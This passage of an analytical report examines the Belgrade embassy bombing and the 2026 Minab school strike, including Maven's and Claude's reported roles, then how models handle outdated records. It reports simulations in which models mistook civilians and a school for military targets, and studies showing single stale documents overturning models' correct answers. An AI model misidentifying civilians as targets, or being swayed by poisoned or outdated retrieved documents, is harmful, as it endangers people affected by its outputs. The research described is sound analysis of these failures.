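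An invented example shows what can go wrong. East Street and West Street run north from a river, side by side. On East Street, a hotel at number 10 stands 200 metres from the river and an office at number 30 stands 600 metres from it. Twenty numbers cover 400 metres, or 20 metres per number, so number 2 should be here:

distance from the river = 200 + (2 − 10) × 20 = 40 metres

The analyst draws a line across to West Street and marks the building 40 metres from the river as number 2. But if the numbers on West Street start at a square 300 metres further north, number 2 is 340 metres from the river and the estimate is 300 metres out. If West Street is 800 metres long and its numbers start at the far end, the error is 720 metres. If the even numbers are on the opposite side, the analyst may get the distance right and still pick a building on the wrong side of the road.

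The analyst needs a known address on West Street itself. Another landmark on East Street, such as a shop at number 20 exactly 400 metres from the river, would fit the formula and make the analyst more confident, but it would not be evidence about West Street. Pickering acknowledged that the CIA did not know for certain how the numbers ran on Bulevar Umetnosti, and that several of the assumptions were wrong. The officer's estimate gave the location of the Chinese embassy, which stood on a small side street about 300 metres from the arms agency.

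### Why the checks did not find the error

The CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings. According to Tenet, nobody at any of them explained or questioned how the officer had found the building, and the location "took on the mantle of fact". The CIA had no written procedure for such work. It is still unclear whether the officer had expressed any doubt. The CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) shows that a disciplinary board was asking about this in October 1999, but the declassified memo contains only the questions.

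The CIA sent the package without a caveat about the location, so the Joint Staff at the Pentagon and the US European Command received an estimate in the form of exact coordinates. Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, argued that senior officers would have challenged the location if the package had described how analysts found it. That is plausible, though Hamre also said that reviewers at this stage did not normally question the method.

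The package's route made matters worse. The CIA sent it to the Pentagon and, for information, to its own representative at European Command. The review that should have followed in Washington did not happen, and the same package looked complete when it came back from Europe. Tenet told the committee that everybody had assumed someone else would validate it.

The reviewers asked whether the arms agency was a lawful and useful target and what else the bombs might damage. Hamre told the hearing that they had noticed a sports facility nearby and timed the attack for midnight so that the facility would be empty. They took care to protect the target's neighbours, but they had misidentified the target building itself.

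Satellite images did not correct them either. Officials in the Defense Department's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) described a fenced site with a block of five or six storeys beside a lower building like a warehouse, which fitted the administrative headquarters they had expected. The images showed no flags or seals, but this was weak evidence that the building was not an embassy, because a flag that is obvious from the street can be very hard to see from above. However, FAIR reports that a senior intelligence official told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government office. The official said this after the strike, when everyone knew what the building was.

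Planners also searched several databases for embassies and other protected places near the target. All of them listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, some four miles away. Their agreement was weak evidence because, as Pickering admitted, the target database and the no-strike list had not been compiled independently, and the same outdated entry had been copied from one to another. Suppose, for illustration, that any one database has a 20% chance of missing an embassy's move. The chance that three independent databases all miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, but if two are copies of the third, the chance is still 20%.

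European Command's database check was circular validation. Staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database, where an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had entered the same mistaken location. The comparison could reveal a mistyped digit, but not whether the arms agency was in the building.

### Databases of targets and "non-targets"

Tenet told the committee that intelligence agencies build their databases to catalogue "targets not non-targets". Analysts track an air-defence battery because it can shoot down aircraft, but they give little attention to a foreign embassy's entry because the embassy poses no threat. American embassies are an exception, since planners may need to evacuate them.

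These priorities are reasonable unless someone also uses the records to decide what not to strike. A no-strike list contains only non-targets, so it depends on the entries that analysts have the least reason to update. Hamre thought the list was a sound idea but its data were inadequate.

The embassy's new address was in the telephone book and on the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the building. A 1997 intelligence report on another subject also gave the address, but nobody copied it into a database. Tenet said that managers often cut database work first when money was short, and that staff regarded it as unrewarding. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that Tenet had called for accurate and current databases in a secret strategy paper in March 1999, two months before the strike.

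Committee members asked whether Yugoslavia had been a low priority, as one agency had told them. Tenet strongly disagreed, saying that the Balkans had been in the top tier for years, but he conceded that database work might not have had the same priority. Analysts can evidently give a country a great deal of attention while the list of embassies there goes out of date.

### The officer who telephoned Naples

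One CIA officer suspected the location was wrong. Targeting was not part of his job, and he had learned of the proposal by chance. He remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the arms agency a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples, told him about the discrepancy and said he was trying to resolve it. That evening he found more information that supported his view, but he left for a training course without managing to pass it on, and he did not yet know that the building was on the target list.

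He found out when he returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, with the strike due that night. He could not reach the man he had spoken to on Tuesday, and a second officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The people at the other end later said they had understood him to mean it was still a legitimate target belonging to the agency.

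The New York Times account, as FAIR summarises it, starts earlier, eight days before the strike, when the officer called the mapping agency. The agency tried but failed to arrange a meeting between him and the analyst who had located the target. It later sent him six more images, which convinced him that the building was the wrong one. In this version, he had heard that the real headquarters was 1,000 yards to the south, about three times the distance Tenet gave.

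Officers in Europe had the authority to stop a strike, and Hamre said they had used it several times during the campaign when late information raised doubts. For them to stop this strike, someone had to understand the warning as a reason to do so. A statement such as "I think this is the wrong building, and I do not know what is in it" would have been harder to misunderstand than a query about a headquarters. A warning that the building was an embassy would have stopped the strike at once, but the officer never suspected that it was one.

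Some CIA and Defense Department employees knew exactly where the Chinese embassy was, but nobody showed them the target package. Tenet explained that "we were not looking for it". The planners were looking for the arms agency, and may have assumed that a former resident of Belgrade had nothing to add. If they had shown that person a photograph of the building and asked what it was, they might have learned within a minute that it was the embassy. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001) reports a similar complaint from a CIA officer, who said in a lawsuit that his boss could have prevented the strike by consulting sources who knew the city.

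The planners needed to ask someone who had been to the building or walked past it. Asking regional specialists would not have been enough. The CIA's Balkan Task Force followed the electronic discussion of the target without taking part, but its analysts had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake, according to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999).

### What the old record did and did not cause

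The usual summary is that the United States bombed the embassy because it used an old map. Within two days of the strike, an unnamed official had already suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* that the planners might have been using old maps of Belgrade.

The officer chose the wrong building by extrapolating street numbers, without using the embassy's recorded address, so the outdated record did not cause the misidentification. The record mattered later, when planners searched for protected sites near the coordinates and found none. A correct entry would have shown them an embassy at the target. Tenet testified that accurate databases would have exposed the misidentification, but he went too far when he also said that with them it "would not have occurred".

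The map was slightly more to blame than Tenet allowed. The officer was working on the 1997 map, and he would probably have noticed if it had labelled the building as the Chinese embassy. He would still have been lucky to catch the error, because if the estimated location had been a block of flats 300 metres in another direction, even a perfect list of embassies would not have revealed it.

A comparison with the rest of the campaign also suggests that the method was at fault. NATO struck over 900 targets, and Hamre knew of no other case in which planners had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building. Planners used the poorly maintained databases throughout the campaign, but according to Pickering they used the street-number technique only for this target. One case cannot show how often extrapolating from street numbers gives the wrong location.

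### China's rejection and the claims of intent

China did not accept that the strike was an accident. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists five objections. The ministry argued first that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and second that it must have known the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade. Third, the ministry said it made no sense to locate a bombing target with a technique meant for soldiers in the field. Fourth, it said American databases were updated frequently and separated targets from protected sites. Fifth, it found it inconceivable that every stage of the review had failed.

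In October 1999 the London Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken, citing unnamed NATO military sources, reported that the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was transmitting Yugoslav army signals. The secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, called the story "balderdash", according to CJR, an American journalism review.

Pickering had already told officials in Beijing why the strike could not have been deliberate. He argued that bombing the embassy damaged relations with China, which President Clinton had defended against critics at home, and antagonised a permanent member of the UN Security Council whose support Washington needed to end the war. He also argued that a conspiracy was inconceivable because the errors had arisen in three separate areas, some of them as early as 1997. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who wanted to hit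 the embassy needed only to supply its coordinates under another name, and the databases would have been out of date anyway.

Journalists' later inquiries mostly supported the American account. William Arkin investigated the strike for the Washington Post and concluded that the CIA had mislocated the address. He gave a blunt version of events in Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000). The New York Times interviewed more than 30 officials and found no evidence of a deliberate act, describing instead a "bizarre chain of missteps". FAIR objected that the claims of intent came mostly from European officers, but that Arkin had spoken only to American air staff and the Times had identified none of its unnamed sources as European.

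The evidence for a mistake is considerably stronger than the evidence for a deliberate strike. The CIA's internal memos from 1999 describe the strike as an error of location, and the calls made by the officer who doubted the target fit that explanation. China's first objection is partly right, since some American officials did know the embassy's address. But the Chinese argument assumes that everyone in the government knew what any one official knew, and the testimony describes in detail how that knowledge failed to reach the planners. Still, most of this evidence comes from the government that dropped the bombs, so it cannot rule out a secret decision by a few people to hit the embassy.

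### What Washington changed

Tenet and Pickering announced several reforms. American agencies would have to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and the Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency set up rapid procedures for urgent database corrections. New maps of Belgrade marked diplomatic and other protected sites. In future wars, the United States would ask other governments to help locate their buildings.

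Other measures dealt with the original mistake. Hamre proposed that target folders describe how analysts had located a target, with a higher standard for city offices than for an oil refinery, which anyone can recognise from the air. He told the hearing that the Joint Staff would now review every target proposed in Washington. Tenet wanted people who knew a city to examine the images and sign off on each target there. Hamre pointed out that this would be difficult in a larger war, since the coalition had flown 2,000 strikes a night against Iraq in 1991. But he agreed that such people should at least help compile the no-strike list.

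In April 2000 the CIA also dismissed one employee and disciplined six others, including a senior officer, according to Swan (2000) in *CIA-Embassy*. A lawyer for one of them called the group scapegoats for a faulty system. The Independent reported that Tenet commended the officer who had tried to raise the alarm.

A caveat about the method used to locate the target would have been the most useful of these changes, because it could expose a wrong location for any kind of building. The duty to report relocations protects only embassies, which are few and have public addresses. For hospitals and schools, such as the one in the 2026 Minab strike, planners would still depend on someone noticing a change and reporting it to the right database.

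## Validating targets with AI software: the Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. Planners seem to have had the right coordinates for a building whose use had changed about ten years earlier, whereas the planners of the Belgrade strike had looked for a real arms agency and picked the wrong building.

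The US military used the Maven Smart System to plan its strikes, and critics soon suspected that AI had chosen the school. The Pentagon's findings are still secret. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an officer from outside Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and that CENTCOM held on to it. According to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ruled out any release before the elections of 3 November. Two weeks after those elections, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still assessing the strike's legality from "the available evidence". Most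 of the public evidence about the cause comes from satellite images and anonymous officials.

### The morning of the strike

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from videos, interviews and human-rights reports. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). But a father told the newspaper that he reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside the door when the first missile hit.

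Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, reports that Bloomberg's September investigation counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles on the school and its grounds. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes three strikes. The father heard three or four explosions, but some may have come from the base, since AP found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

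There is much less doubt about who carried out the strike. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of the military's routine damage assessment had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. In late June, President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us."

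The most detailed count of the dead comes from Airwars, a research group in London. AP reports that Airwars identified 157 people by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. The group estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. In September, the journalist Jeremy Scahill announced a count of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children (Scahill, 2026). A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

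News outlets relay different figures from Iranian state media. AP gives a total of 168 and the Post at least 175, while CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. Airwars found only 123 children, so somebody may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of children.

### How the school stayed on the target list

A 2013 satellite image shows the school building and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Post's analysis of later images found a wall between them from 2015, and separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. By 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's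 summary of Bloomberg. In 2022 further walls separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings.

The school was much easier to identify from above than the hypothetical clinic in a former truck workshop, because it had a visible playground, while the workshop looked the same after its use changed. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families. Experts told the Post that neither the parents' jobs nor the school's position beside a base made it a lawful target.

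In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and the people choosing targets never saw the note. An American official went further, telling AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Analysts reviewed the building several times after that without updating its entry. Each review probably made the entry look better supported, though none seems to have added evidence about what the building was.

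Reports disagree about what the entry contained. One of the Post's sources said the military had listed the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether planners had mistaken the school for it. The Decoder gives the old classification as "naval facility". If the school building had its own entry as a factory, somebody had made a specific false claim about it. If it was one of several buildings under a general entry for the base, perhaps nobody had asked about it separately for years.

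The second possibility is part of a reconstruction by Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology who served as an intelligence officer in the 1999 Kosovo war. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, Lindsay (2026) stresses that much of it is speculation. In this version, the whole base had one entry in the database, and planners had placed an aimpoint on the future school while it was still a military building. The target then stayed in a contingency plan that staff reviewed periodically. A reviewer checking whether the naval base was still active would have correctly concluded that it was and left the aimpoint in place. Lindsay's main evidence for an intelligence error is the damage, because a missile that lands in the middle of a building probably hit the target its planners chose.

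### What seven-year-old imagery would have shown

According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. The imagery's age does not explain the error well, though many accounts treat it as the explanation. An image from 2019 would have been taken at least three years after the new entrances appeared and a year after the image in which Bloomberg found a football pitch. Old imagery could fail to show the school only if it dated from before about 2015.

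Several explanations could reconcile the reports. Reviewers may have looked at the 2019 image and failed to recognise a school. Lindsay points out that analysts often work from black-and-white pictures, in which pink walls and murals would not stand out, and that people who have examined hundreds of targets find it hard to see an old one afresh. Reviewers may instead have checked the entry without opening the image. A source or reporter may also have confused the imagery with the analyst's note, as both were seven years old.

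These possibilities call for different remedies. A newer photograph would not have helped a reviewer who could not recognise a playground in the old one, or who opened neither. Comparing two photographs might have helped. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones, because the new wall and entrance show that the site had changed, not that it was a school. This is true of the wall, but the pitch was more of a sign of a school in itself.

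### MIDB and its late replacement

The military keeps its records of potential targets in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and one organisation responsible for keeping its record current. A person who knows the process told the Post that for Minab this was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's own intelligence staff, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

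The problem was well known. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and that in 2020 Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system. The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which would automate much of the work, but MARS is years behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and instead described the work of the agency's analysts as thorough.

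MARS might not have saved the school even if it had arrived on time. The 2019 note was in a separate tool, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. A faster database with the same missing links would have held the same wrong entry. Even with a link, a person or a program would have had to compare the note with the entry and decide which was right.

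American commanders can also try to catch such errors by asking for target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anybody started the vetting process. Legal review could not replace vetting, because a lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base can correctly conclude that the base is a lawful target. Reviewers were misled in much the same way over Belgrade.

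### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That figure measures how fast the military attacked, not how long anyone spent examining each target, though the two are easy to confuse. Planners had built target lists for years, and many people can review targets at once. If a careful check takes an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week.

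The military seems to have been short of time and people. The Post reported that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, but it could not establish whether the school was among them. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again.

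Hegseth had also ordered deep cuts to the units that work to prevent civilian deaths. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that staffing fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and from ten people to one at CENTCOM. No official from these units reviewed the Minab site. According to Wes Bryant, who joined one of the offices in 2024, it had been updating the no-strike lists until the cuts stopped that work. Bryant also told AP that the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there. There is no evidence on whether the office would have reached Minab in its updates before the strike.

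The shortage of targeting specialists goes back further. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

In a more damaging report, three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Bloomberg, however, reported that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and that it did not.

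Both reports can be true. A program can identify an old entry from its date alone, but to identify a wrong one it must compare the entry with something else, such as a new image or a list of schools. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the platform with the alerts was Maven or another system.

An age warning can be easy to dismiss if it appears on nearly everything. Nobody has published the real proportion of entries that carry one, but suppose, with invented figures, that it appears on 80% of entries that are still correct and on all entries that are wrong. Its likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so a warning raises the odds of an error by only a quarter. A commander with 1,000 targets would see at least 800 warnings. That might explain why commanders ignored them, but it does not justify it, because the warnings were meant to make them recheck the entries, not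 guess whether they were wrong.

### What Maven and Claude are reported to have done

The term "AI" covers several functions of Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists six basic capabilities from Palantir's documentation, including target management, object detection in images and generative AI. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who said the military used Maven in Iran to combine radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identify the unit best placed to strike a target, and generate options for the attack. A system could perform all of these functions well even if the target's description was wrong.

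Some reports give Maven a larger role. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended striking the school site. But CNN's sources said that CENTCOM had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information.

These accounts may describe the same events in different words. If Maven ranks entries from an existing list, it can "recommend" a site that analysts had labelled long before. A former senior defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Lindsay also thinks Maven may have drawn its recommendations from a database of approved targets.

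The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising relevant documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Anthropic declined to comment to the Post in March. It was then suing the administration, which had called it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

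No version of Claude can have created the false label, because the military had classified the building as a naval site before the analyst's note of 2019, and Claude did not exist until years later. This conclusion does not depend on anonymous sources agreeing. Claude could have repeated the label in a summary, and a fluent summary might have made the old entry look more current than it was, but no report shows that this happened.

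Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The reply reasonably describes who owns the data, but it does not explain why some of Maven's users believed the system would find the deficiencies for them. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that look for such inconsistencies.

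### Human error that AI might have caught

Albergotti published the first detailed case against blaming AI less than three weeks after the strike. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. An internet search might have been enough to catch the mistake, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

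According to Albergotti, the military's AI was then designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and a base that had been on a list for years was neither. Human reviewers would normally recheck such a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked. This arrangement is weak because the software is used only after a person has noticed an anomaly.

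Albergotti wrote before the 2019 note and the ignored alerts were reported. An analyst had already caught the error, so a better detector would not have been enough without a way to get its corrections into the database. Current models might also have failed to recognise the school. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of a Bloomberg report from November, reports that leading AI models regularly mistook civilians, ambulances, surrendering soldiers and a school in Iran for military targets in simulated scenarios. This is a reason to doubt Albergotti's confidence, but without error rates for the models and for people given the same material, it does not show that models are worse than analysts.

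### An old-fashioned organisational failure

Lindsay doubts that AI caused the error and thinks it much more likely that the military failed "the old-fashioned way". He argues that existing assessments tend to persist because leaving one alone is easier than pushing to change it. Officers then present the target on a slide to tired and hurried colleagues, and each approval makes it look more certain. He compares this with the reviews before the Belgrade strike, when General Wesley Clark wanted 2,000 targets and staff called the goal "T2K".

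Later reporting supports much of this. Repeated reviews left the entry unchanged, and a note was left in an unconnected tool. These are the kind of failures Lindsay had in mind, but his account was wrong, or at least incomplete, in supposing that analysts had simply missed the signs. The comparison with Belgrade is also limited, because a correct entry would have taken the Minab building off the target list, while the Belgrade error did not start with an outdated record.

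Lindsay concedes that Maven and Claude may have made the rush to 1,000 targets possible. If the military could not have prepared so many targets without the software, the software contributed to the shortage of time, even though it did not mislabel the school.

### A faulty decision process, whatever the tool

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon's process for selecting targets is deeply flawed and that AI makes its errors faster and more numerous. Crootof considers whether AI was involved to be the wrong question. In Afghanistan, American strikes hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed ten civilians in 2021, both without generative AI. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

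Crootof puts much of the blame on the dismantling of the Pentagon's programme to reduce such harm. Starting in 2022, the department had published an action plan and hired about 166 people. The timing only partly supports this argument, because the entry for Minab stayed wrong from 2019 onwards, including the years when the Pentagon was hiring these staff. The programme might have caught the error with more time, but it had not done so when Hegseth cut it.

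Her argument is also so broad that it is hard to test, since any strike on a school shows that some process failed. It is more useful when applied to a particular step, such as the decision to make vetting optional or to let commanders bypass an alert without giving a reason.

### Too much reliance on AI, as one cause among several

The officials whom Bloomberg quoted in September blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts as well as AI, though the headline of Erfan's newsletter implies that they blamed only AI. A summary in Vedomosti likewise lists excessive trust in AI alongside old intelligence and late updates to the imagery. The officials argued that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that some people relied on it to catch errors it was not checking for.

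This is plausible, and the staff's reported expectation is the best evidence for it. But that expectation mattered only if someone acted on it. Reliance on AI removed a check if an analyst had time to examine the site but moved on because Maven had raised no flag, whereas the deadline was responsible if the analyst had too little time anyway. The sources also have interests to protect, since staff who missed an error may prefer to blame the software and Palantir has reason to blame the data.

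On the present evidence, Lindsay best explains how a school got on the target list and stayed there. Nothing in the later reports requires AI to explain this. The military may still have missed its last chance to notice the mistake because it relied on Maven, but the evidence for this comes from a few anonymous officials. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. Even if he is right, that person may have approved the target without examining it.

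### The records that could settle the dispute

Several facts that the Pentagon probably has would separate these explanations.

| Record | Would support over-reliance on AI | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history of the target entry | Maven added the school building as a new target | Planners had added it before 2015 |
| Log of the final review | Staff skipped a check because they expected Maven to do it | Staff had no time for the check, or did it and misread the image |
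| Maven's training material and screens | They implied that an unflagged target had passed a check of its intelligence | They told users to verify the intelligence themselves |
| Log of the alerts | Alerts appeared only outside Maven, where its users would not see them | Commanders saw an alert on this target and dismissed it |

Investigators could test Albergotti's claim that AI might have caught the error by giving Maven, or another model, the files as they stood on 27 February and checking whether it flagged the target. They would have to include many correct targets too, since a model that flags everything would also flag the school. Crootof's argument would be stronger if many of the entries for the other 1,000 or so targets were outdated, because that would point to a general weakness in the process rather than an isolated error.

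A standard review might have answered some of this. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence in a third stage of damage assessment. As of early July, nobody had ordered that assessment for Minab, according to Cohen. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, while another source said both could have gone ahead at once. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CENTCOM gave only a handful of officers access to those accounts while American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

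## Checking whether a record or a model's knowledge is out of date

A target list goes out of date even if every entry was correct on the day an analyst wrote it. As an illustration, take an invented rate: 2% of sites change their function each year, and nobody corrects the records. After t years, the share of entries that are still correct is:

share still correct = 0.98^t

After ten years, about 82% of the entries are still correct, so about 180 in a list of 1,000 are wrong. The table shows how the number of wrong entries per 1,000 depends on the rate and the age of the list.

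| Sites that change each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 96 | 182 |
| 2% | 96 | 183 | 332 |
| 5% | 226 | 401 | 642 |

An agency can estimate the yearly rate at which its own records go out of date by rechecking a random sample. If 40 out of 200 ten-year-old entries are now wrong, the rate is 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 3%.

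The formula assumes that all sites are equally likely to change and that they change independently. But an army that closes a base may hand over ten buildings in a month. The wrong entries are then concentrated at that base, and a sample that happens to leave it out will make the list look more accurate than it is.

### Which records to recheck first

Few agencies can recheck everything at once. A sensible order depends on how likely each record is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do:

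chance of error = 1 − (1 − yearly chance of change)^(years since last observation)

priority = chance of error × cost of acting on a wrong record

The next table applies this to three invented records, with the cost on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Record | Years since last observation | Yearly chance of change | Chance of error | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 20 | 0.6 |
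| Truck workshop at the edge of a town | 5 | 3% | 14% | 100 | 14 |
| Rented warehouse in a port | 2 | 10% | 19% | 10 | 1.9 |

An analyst who checked the oldest records first would start with the refinery, which is very unlikely to have changed use. Sorting by the chance of error would put the warehouse first. The workshop has the highest priority because its new occupants could be patients or schoolchildren. The harm assigned to each error is a judgement, but the workshop would still come first if its figure were only a fifth as high. An embassy would also rank high, even though embassies seldom move. The agencies behind the Belgrade strike gave such entries little attention.

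### Databases, retrieved documents and training cutoffs

In model-assisted analysis, an outdated fact can come from the database, from a document the model retrieves, or from the model's training. Correcting one does not correct the others. If an analyst changes the entry for the hall from "workshop" to "clinic", a search program may still find a six-year-old report that calls it a workshop. Even if the analyst also removes the report, the model may still call the hall a workshop because it learned the old name from maps and articles during training. All three sources may come from a single observation, in which case their agreement is circular validation.

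A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data end. *Re-Search* (2026) lists developers' stated cutoffs as July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. Without a search tool or a document, neither model can have information about a clinic that opened in 2026.

A model's knowledge also becomes patchy before its training cutoff, because much of the text about a subject may predate a recent change. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested twelve models on medical advice that had been reversed. The models were almost always right about reversals made years before their training, but on recent ones GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways.

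Retrieval is the usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge, but it brings in old documents as well as new ones. In *HoH* (2025), search results included outdated documents for more than half of the questions. These documents harmed the models' answers much more than irrelevant passages did.

### Whether models notice that a document is outdated

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 facts in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms that were once true but had since changed. They first asked each model a question without any document. If the answer was correct, they asked again with one genuine but outdated document.

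In one comparison, a Llama model answered 53 questions correctly and a Qwen model answered 51 before seeing the outdated document. The document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's, although the researchers had not told the models to trust it. When they told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The lower figures are better evidence of a weakness, because the higher ones include answers that changed because the models followed instructions. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was also vulnerable, and one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

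The four open models tested on all the subjects followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. A model's acceptance of a document is therefore weak evidence that the document is current.

Adding dates alone changed the models' answers little. For 50 of the facts, the researchers gave the models the same old document with two different answering dates, one when the document was still valid and one when it was outdated. If the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

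This remedy is hard to apply to buildings. A court ruling or a new medical guideline shows when the old rule ended, but an army doesn't tell its enemies when it leaves a workshop. The database gives the date of the entry but no end date, which is close to the version of the experiment in which the models did badly. An agency could set its own expiry date, after which nobody may rely on the entry without a new observation. Large models might respond to such a date as they did to a real end date, though the experiment did not test this.

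Ranking newer documents higher in the search results reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document up the list. A recently reworded database remark could have the same effect.

### New documents that contradict what a model has learned

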